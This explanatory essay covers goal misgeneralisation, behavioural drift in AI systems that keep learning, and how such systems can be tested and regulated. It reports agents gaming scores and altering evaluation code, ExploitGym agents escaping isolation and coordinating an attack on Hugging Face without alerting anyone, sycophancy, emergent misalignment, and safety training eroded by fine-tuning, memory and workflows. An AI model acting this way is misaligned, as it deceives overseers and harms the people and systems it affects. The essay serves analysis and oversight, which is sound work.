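In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to raise a language model's benchmark score by training it further. GPT-5.1 Codex Max generally showed awareness of the rules, but in ten-hour runs on a test of calling software functions, it gamed the score with three of the four models it was given. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists similar reports from 2025 about OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

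None of this directly repeats Pan and colleagues' work, and an agent may game a score without any feedback loop. A cleaner test would be to run the same model with and without its record of earlier scores and check whether the gap between measured and unmeasured results grows only with the record.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Some agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At first they seemed to be trying to get the test answers, Fortune (2026) reported that month.

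METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revised that account in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the program that scored them worked. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

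Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended weakness. The agents soon found a way to produce a passing answer without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

METR classified the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. These figures are rough because METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

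The agents' behaviour fits reward-seeking best, since they worked towards a passing score instead of the result it was supposed to measure. Whether it was also goal misgeneralisation depends on their training, which METR did not examine. If training had rewarded only honest solutions, "get a passing score" would be a substitute aim like "move right". If training had also rewarded undetected cheating, the agents would have learned the behaviour that a faulty reward reinforced. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together.

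The agents' behaviour before July is evidence against a pure case of goal misgeneralisation, which requires good behaviour in training. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

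Reward-seeking doesn't explain everything either, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that training caused the behaviour, the agents applied a habit meant for approved teamwork to a group that was breaking the rules, and this part of the case would fit goal misgeneralisation well. METR did not test this explanation.

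### Would the proposed remedies work?

More varied training works well when developers know what to vary. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

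It is hard to predict which variations the training data should include. The agent in the follow-up study had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's dinners with friends and keeps booking restaurants after she starts to prefer video calls. Few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

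**Asking when uncertain** requires a system to keep several policies that fit its training data and consult a person when the policies disagree. The two sets of flight weights disagree about the new flights, so the assistant would ask Alice. But policies trained in the same way can share a mistake. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across training runs with different random starts, so a system that combined their CoinRun agents would probably run past the coin without asking anyone. If the system instead kept every policy that fits the data, some of them would nearly always disagree, and it would keep interrupting people. Gopher's "What's 6?" also shows that a model can learn to ask questions without learning their purpose.

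Telling agents explicitly what is allowed helps to some extent. In earlier versions of *PostTrainBench*, which used simpler prompts, one agent altered the evaluation code and another downloaded a ready-trained model. In a later version, one agent reread its instructions and concluded that it had to use the model it had been given. The ExploitGym instructions also clearly allowed only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, but the agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it.

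A common objection to this worry is that an agent able to understand a new environment will also understand its instructions better. This answers the simplest examples well. Nobody told the CoinRun agent in words what to collect, and a current language model told to fetch the coin would know what a coin is. Better understanding should make misreadings like Gopher's rarer.

An agent may not act on what it understands. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently, as when a better map helps a delivery robot reach the wrong desk sooner.

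The July agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out, so an agent that recognizes the problem can hold back. But of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, and METR found none that tried to alert a person.

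## How can learning after deployment change a system for the worse?

A system that behaves well at release can get worse in use, because the experience it learns from can mislead it. *Behavioural drift* is a gradual change away from the behaviour that testers examined. The change can also be sudden, as it was when an X-15 rocket plane broke up on 15 November 1967. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call this the first and only aerospace accident in which crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

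### A controller that tuned itself

The X-15 climbed to the edge of space and glided back. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down, so no single control setting was ideal at both altitudes. One of the three X-15s carried a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own *gain*, the number of degrees it turned a tail surface for each degree per second of unwanted rotation.

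NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set its gain, the strength of its corrections, without measuring the air. The MH-96 raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, which meant that the corrections were almost too strong, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a set limit.

A simplified example shows why the gain has to fall during descent. Let K be the gain and L the effect of the tail surface, and suppose that each correction multiplies the rate of rotation by (1 − KL). At high altitude, with L = 0.05 and K = 10, each correction halves the rate. Lower down, L might be 0.4. If K is still 10, the multiplier is −3, so each correction reverses the rotation and triples its rate. K has to drop below 5 for the corrections to slow the rotation again.

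Slack in the control linkages could delay this drop in gain by hiding small oscillations from the controller. The tail surfaces also couldn't turn faster than 26 degrees a second. When a command required faster movement, large, slow signals could mask the rapid oscillation that normally made the controller reduce its gain. The gain then rose further, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

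On the fatal flight, the controller failed after a chain of other problems. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces these back to an experiment in a wingtip pod. A minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the equipment before it was installed.

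The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported malfunction lights, but ground controllers let the mission continue and repeatedly told him he was doing well. They couldn't see that the aircraft was slowly turning sideways because the control room had no heading display, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. Adams also seems to have misread an instrument with two display modes. The aircraft went into a spin at 230,000 feet and came out of it at 118,000 feet in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed, and about 17 seconds later the aircraft started to break up.

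The original accident board and Barshi and colleagues agree that the controller caused the break-up. The board attributed the earlier loss of heading to distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the electrical fault, and think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. They also think the oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to, though he was under an extremely high workload.

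The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, but NASA judged the aircraft that carried it better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere. NASA recorded only two persistent failures that affected the MH-96's performance in 65 flights.

### Learning from approval

The MH-96 relied on a signal that stopped being informative under unusual conditions. User approval can also be an unreliable signal for a language model, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

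In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained the new version before releasing it, partly on ratings that users had already given, so this was a discrete update rather than live learning.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

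Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply wins whenever the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

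How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports results from retraining the model without the new signal, which would be the most direct test.

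OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence that it was safe, since such trials rely partly on the same kind of ratings that had rewarded flattery in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also said it would announce subtle updates and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

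Learning from approval has therefore worsened a deployed system used by hundreds of millions of people, but its developer could withdraw the update. Faster updating would leave less time to notice a fault. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to recognise this one, whereas Cursor can update its code-suggestion model several times in one day. Cursor's task is much narrower, though, and programmers can often see that a suggestion is bad.

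In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that it presented as learning from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned.

A model that keeps learning from user approval could also gradually become less likely to refuse requests. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights according to what satisfies users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns to comply. But attackers are also satisfied when it complies, so it can't use satisfaction scores to distinguish them from honest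 users. The essay argues that this could happen but doesn't claim that anyone has observed it.

### Losing safety training to harmless data

Catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's safety training as well as its skills, because the same weights hold both. This can happen even when the new training data contains nothing harmful.

For example, suppose a model answers a request whenever c − h is positive, where h is how harmful the request looks on a scale from 0 to 10, and c is the model's general tendency to comply. With c = 4, the model refuses a request that scores 6. A company then trains it on customer questions that all score close to 0 and all have helpful answers. A higher c makes all of those answers more likely, and the data contain no refusals that would push c back down. If training raises c to 7, the model will answer the request it used to refuse.

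Real models are far more complicated, but they can fail in the same way. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two models with safety training, became less safe after further training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. It also warns that attackers could look for the innocent datasets that do the most damage. A filter that searches training data for harmful content would be unlikely to catch them.

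Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline in models that produce their own training material. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended, harmful results. In one method they tested, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Over 200 steps of this training, the share of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests trended downwards. The models became less safe even when their training material contained nothing explicitly harmful.

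Some of these models started from base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so their results are weaker evidence that self-training erases safety training. AgentGen and SEAgent provide stronger evidence. AgentGen started from an instruction-trained Llama model and also became less safe after training on tasks it had generated. SEAgent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before its self-training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

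These results come from experiments, though companies use the same kind of further training to customise models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a model learning continuously from its users could lose its safety training in the same way, but this has not yet been shown.

An obvious remedy is replay, in which a developer mixes examples of proper refusals into the new data. Shao and colleagues point out that this is harder when an agent generates its own data. They instead gave one Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training afterwards, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

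### Bad behaviour that spreads from one task to others

Training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it then behaved badly when they asked it questions unrelated to code.

Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports that the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also reports that about 20% of the trained model's answers to a particular set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, the trained model answered that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The 20% applies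 only to those questions, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

The same effect appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba. According to Nature Asia, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour, which then appears in other tasks. It remained unclear how the behaviour spreads.

One possible explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. A model could learn to write insecure code by changing only how it codes, or by becoming more like someone who would write such code on purpose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found evidence for the second. It separated the model's internal activity into features, patterns that researchers can often interpret. Artificially activating one of these features pushed the original model towards misalignment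 more effectively than activating any other.

In the model's original training text, quotes from morally questionable characters activated this feature most strongly. So did prompts that try to get past a model's safety training by changing its persona. The paper calls the feature a "toxic persona". If this explanation is right, developers could watch the feature during training and might catch the problem before it appeared in the model's answers.

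The damage is also uneven, and this seems to depend partly on the model's state before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the models' internal activity before that training as they processed the test questions, and used it to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also found that the training shifted internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which would help explain how the behaviour spreads.

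Zhang and colleagues then tried to prevent the spread by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong example of a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, though schedules they didn't try might still work.

The evidence for emergent misalignment comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately chose bad training data. A coding assistant that learned from the suggestions programmers accepted could collect similar data by accident, since programmers often miss security flaws. But it would also learn from a lot of sound code, and it is uncertain whether training on that mixture would still cause misalignment.

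### Drift through memory, tools and workflows

A frozen model's behaviour can drift too, because it also depends on what the model reads. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down the strategies it learned. When they then asked it for harmful programs, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

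An agent can also learn the wrong way to please people from its memories. In one simulation, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B stored its past actions and the ratings they received. The researchers tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Its records didn't include the cost to the company, so nothing in its memory contradicted that conclusion.

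A larger test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history of past successes, then asked a new question for which the old approach was wrong. In one case, reassurance and deep breathing had worked for earlier patients, and the agent recommended them to someone who had been shot. Leading models gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases, although GPT-5 consistently did best. Without these histories, no model gave an unsafe answer. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, these rates measure how easily models follow a bad precedent, not how often an ordinary memory would contain one. Attackers can also corrupt an agent's memory.

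Saved tools can carry a mistake from one job to the next. An agent might write and save a program that unpacks compressed archives. If the program trusts the file names inside an archive, a malicious archive can use a name such as "../etc/passwd" to overwrite a file outside the intended folder. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks like this, and on average the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of those cases the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Much of this is ordinary insecure programming rather than drift, since a faulty tool was that way from the start, but saving the tool makes the fault recur.

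Agents also rarely noticed malicious code that the researchers had hidden in popular public software. The best of six models refused to turn the infected software into a tool only 7.28% of the time.

A *workflow* is the sequence of steps in which an agent system uses its models. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for a workflow that did better on coding problems. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts at each problem and then combined or chose between them. With it, the system refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, even though the design looked harmless.

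Choosing among three attempts can account for most of that drop. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, which would make refusals somewhat more common. Shao and colleagues saw this kind of preference in one example, where the final step passed over a harmless simulation and chose a more detailed program that really communicated with an attacker's server.

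They also tested simple fixes. For memory, they told the agent that its records were only for reference and that it had to decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the final step to pay attention to safety.

| Test | Before | After the change | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, with stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Unsafe answers, with misleading histories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
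| Harmful requests refused, with new workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these instructions restored the original behaviour. A warning about unsafe code was much more effective for tools from the internet, raising refusals from 7.28% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for another. To judge how useful the warning is, we would also need to know how much harmless software it makes agents reject.

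These tests were all experiments, but the GPT-4o case provides a little evidence from real use. OpenAI says that stored memories of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

An operator can undo this kind of drift by clearing the memory, but that also erases the useful lessons. To keep them, someone would have to find the record that caused the drift and delete only that. Finding it would have been fairly easy in the refund simulation, because the logs narrowed the search to ten rounds.

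## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

At present, a government institute can test a model's safety and report on it, and the report is useful because people use the same model that the institute tested. If the model keeps learning after release, people use a series of changed versions, and the test results gradually stop applying to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described this problem in January 2026.

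Version numbers and published descriptions of a model go out of date in the same way. After an accident, investigators would also struggle to tell whether the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two caused it. According to the essay, the leading models do not yet learn like this on a large scale, which leaves some time to prepare.

A developer that updates a single model once a month can test it again after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. If a million users each had a copy that changed daily, a test of 1,000 prompts would require a billion answers a day, and the developer would also have to store and run separate weights for each copy. Developers therefore need checks that take fewer resources, but each of the proposed ones has gaps.

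### Staged releases and repeated tests

In a *staged release*, the developer gives an update to a small share of users, watches for problems and then widens access. This catches frequent, visible faults but can miss rare ones. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the first stage covers 5,000, there is a 61% chance that the failure won't occur in that stage. Users may also like a harmful change, as some did in the small trial of the flattering GPT-4o. The developer also keeps the old version and can restore it, which is called *rollback*, but this can't undo what the updated system has already done.

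Developers can also run a fixed set of test prompts on every version, which makes the results comparable but misses any change the prompts don't cover. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, a change few people would have thought to test for. If the system learns from all its conversations, it may also learn from the tests, such as by becoming more cautious when questions sound formal and systematic. Testing a separate copy with learning switched off prevents this, but a developer could still pick whichever updates happen to do well on those particular prompts.

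### What a thousand prompts can detect

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 test prompts at release and to 20 of 1,000 six months later. Its measured failure rate has doubled, from 1% to 2%. If the two runs are independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√[(0.01 × 0.99)/1,000 + (0.02 × 0.98)/1,000] ≈ 0.0054,

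or 0.54 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change is 1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.54, which runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. It includes zero, so the tester can't rule out that nothing has changed.

If the true failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%, a test of this size will give a statistically significant result only about 45% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,300 prompts in each run. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, an 80% chance takes about 23,500 prompts in each run.

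Using the same prompts both times can help. If the same ten prompts still fail and ten more now fail too, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten random changes would all go in the same direction only about once in 500 times. But if the original ten now pass and twenty others fail, the evidence is about as weak as before.

Slow drift is easy to miss if testers compare each version only with the one before. A failure rate that grows by 6% a month goes from 1% to 1.06% in the first month, which is too small a change to detect, but it doubles within a year. Testers should therefore also compare each version with the one they originally approved. More frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

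### Limits on change, logs and internal checks

Another proposal is a *drift bound*, a limit on how far the system may move from the version that testers examined. Crossing it would trigger a new evaluation. Write p(y | z₀, x) for the probability that the released system gives output y to input x, and p(y | zₜ, x) for the probability at a later time t. One possible measure of distance is the average over test inputs of

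½ Σ |p(y | zₜ, x) − p(y | z₀, x)|, summed over all outputs y.

This distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two versions never give the same output. But an average can hide the change that matters. If, out of 1,000 requests, the model starts to comply with 5 that it used to refuse and otherwise stays the same, the distance is only 0.005. A harmless change in writing style could produce a much larger distance. Measuring the distance between the weights doesn't solve this, because a small change in the weights can reverse a close decision.

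Developers could instead keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and confine learning to a changeable part. But the system's answers depend on both parts, so the changeable part can override the safety behaviour. For example, the frozen coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once its own saved strategies were in its context.

Detailed logs of what a system learned from would help investigators find the cause of an accident, especially if they could repeat the learning with one batch of data left out. The logs are less useful for preventing accidents, because even data that looks harmless can weaken safety training. Logs of users' conversations also create a privacy risk.

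The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful about monitoring a model's internal features. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features that produce refusals, a program could check them after every batch of updates. This would be quicker than testing the model on samples from an endless supply of prompts, and it might reveal damage before behaviour changed. But it would miss a model that kept all 50 features and learned a way around them, as well as any danger for which nobody had identified a feature. Current methods also assume that the model stays fixed, and there are no tools yet for tracking a feature through months of learning.

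Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves at release. Before release, testers would run many copies of the system through long periods of simulated use, with both ordinary users and attackers. They would pause the learning at intervals to test each copy, then use the results to train a monitor that predicts which deployed copies are likely to develop problems. Existing monitors are less suitable because developers tune them to the released model, so they may raise alarms about things the system has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure.

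If tiny differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour, such forecasts could fail for the same reason that long-range weather forecasts do. A system may also settle into a lasting pattern that none of the simulated histories reached, so simulation can prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit how much experience a system accumulates, and that pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer predict the system's behaviour.

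### Change control plans in the United States

Medical regulators face an easier version of the problem, because a device has a defined job and its maker usually controls the updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law exempts changes that the FDA has already approved in an optional *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency reviews together with the device.

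The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan should contain:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether the change will happen automatically or manually, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set beforehand.
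- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

Planned changes should be few and specific enough to test, and they must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, software highlights possible cancers in images, and its plan allows faster processing as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug does, because the plan did not include that change.

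The FDA published the current version of this guidance in August 2025. According to the National Law Review, it covers both manual changes and automatic ones, or "continuous learning". The best-documented approved plan, for Caption Health's software, is more cautious. The software uses ultrasound images to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's left ventricle that each beat pumps out.

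The plan described in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* allows four kinds of change: training on more data, using additional ultrasound views, improving how the software implements its algorithms, and making them run faster. Among other conditions, the typical error compared with experts (the root-mean-square difference) must stay within 9.2 percentage points when the software uses all views or a combination of them. Each test set must include a minimum share of new data, and the company may reuse a test set only a limited number of times. These two rules make it harder for a version to pass by fitting old test cases.

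The version the FDA had already cleared had an error of 7.21 points on 186 patient studies. An update could therefore be noticeably less accurate and still meet the published limit, although the full plan may contain stricter conditions. The software also doesn't learn after release, because Caption Health trains and locks each version beforehand. The company intends to have only one version in use in the United States. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a formal order that places this type of device in its middle risk class.

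### The EU's rules on systems that go on learning

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach across many industries. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites Article 3(23), which defines the term as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included the paper.

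The European Commission's *Article 43* contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications if its technical documentation includes them. *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. CERRE concludes that a system may learn from its users without a new assessment if it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

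Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A sepsis alarm could easily create such a loop. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 60 cases. The records show sepsis in only 30 of the 100 patients, so a model retrained on those records will underestimate the risk to similar patients and may stop flagging them.

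The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the date as 2 August 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

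### A sepsis alarm that retrains every month

Suppose a company sells a sepsis alarm as a medical device and retrains it each month on new records from its customers. The table compares the American rules with the EU's AI Act as it will apply from August 2028.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | The FDA reviews the device together with a plan for monthly retraining | The provider defines the monthly changes in the initial conformity assessment |
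| An update within the plan that passes its tests | No new submission; the company documents the change and informs users | No substantial modification |
| An update that fails its tests | The company can't release it under the plan | A new assessment before release, if the change affects compliance |
| Extension from adults to children, which the plan did not include | A new submission | A new assessment, if this alters the intended purpose |

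The outcomes are similar, but the American route is clearer. The FDA has published detailed guidance and approved actual plans, while nobody has yet tested the EU's exception in practice. The exception may not cover a model that engineers retrain, freeze and release each month, because Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The company could instead rely on the general definition, which leaves out planned changes. But CERRE treats routine retraining on fresh data as a grey area, because performance can shift between groups of people.

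The alarm must also satisfy the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the two sets of rules fit together for devices that learn after release.

An update can follow its plan exactly and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The FDA's impact assessment covers effects on the rest of the same device, which would not obviously include another company's product.

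### General-purpose models and agents with memory

The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and makers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But CERRE points out that systems built on these models generally don't undergo an initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare later changes against.

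A company that turns a general chat system into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one. The rule is less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise and compare applications. Agents are harder still, because one with access to a company's files might begin to influence hiring although nobody had deployed it for that purpose. CERRE considers the present rule poorly suited to such cases.

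This gap is wider for agents that save notes to memory. The Act's definition refers to a change to an AI system, so changes to an agent's notes could count, as could changes to its weights. But if an office assistant isn't a high-risk system, a new note doesn't trigger an assessment. And when an agent saves a note that refunds bring high ratings, regulators have no developer update to examine.

Even staged releases have an uncertain legal status. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. If trying a new version on a few volunteers triggered the full set of duties, developers would have a reason to skip the trial.

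### Does approval in advance defeat the purpose?

Adaptation is useful because designers can't foresee everything a system will meet, so requiring them to specify its changes beforehand seems to remove much of the benefit. Caption Health's plan gives this objection some support. If a hospital's scanner produces unusual images, the software can't adjust to them immediately, and the hospital has to wait until the company has trained and tested a new version.

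But a plan doesn't have to predict what a system will learn. The FDA has approved the kind of change Caption Health can make by training its network on more images, and the test that change must pass, but the network can still learn patterns that nobody anticipated. Similarly, a regulator could let the delivery robot learn any route, provided that it stays below a certain speed and keeps clear of people. The robot could then learn about the slow lift, but it would not be allowed to start delivering medicines to patients.

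Approval in advance therefore suits a system that is getting better at a known job. The restriction seems reasonable for a medical device, since doctors need to know what the device is for. Advance approval suits a general assistant much less well, because people want it to learn jobs that nobody listed. A provider could write a very broad plan, but it would then have to test everything the plan allowed. If the plan covered 20 kinds of task and the provider tested each with 2,300 prompts, every update would need 46,000 test answers. For each kind of task, the provider would still have only an 80% chance of noticing that failures had doubled from 1% to 2%.
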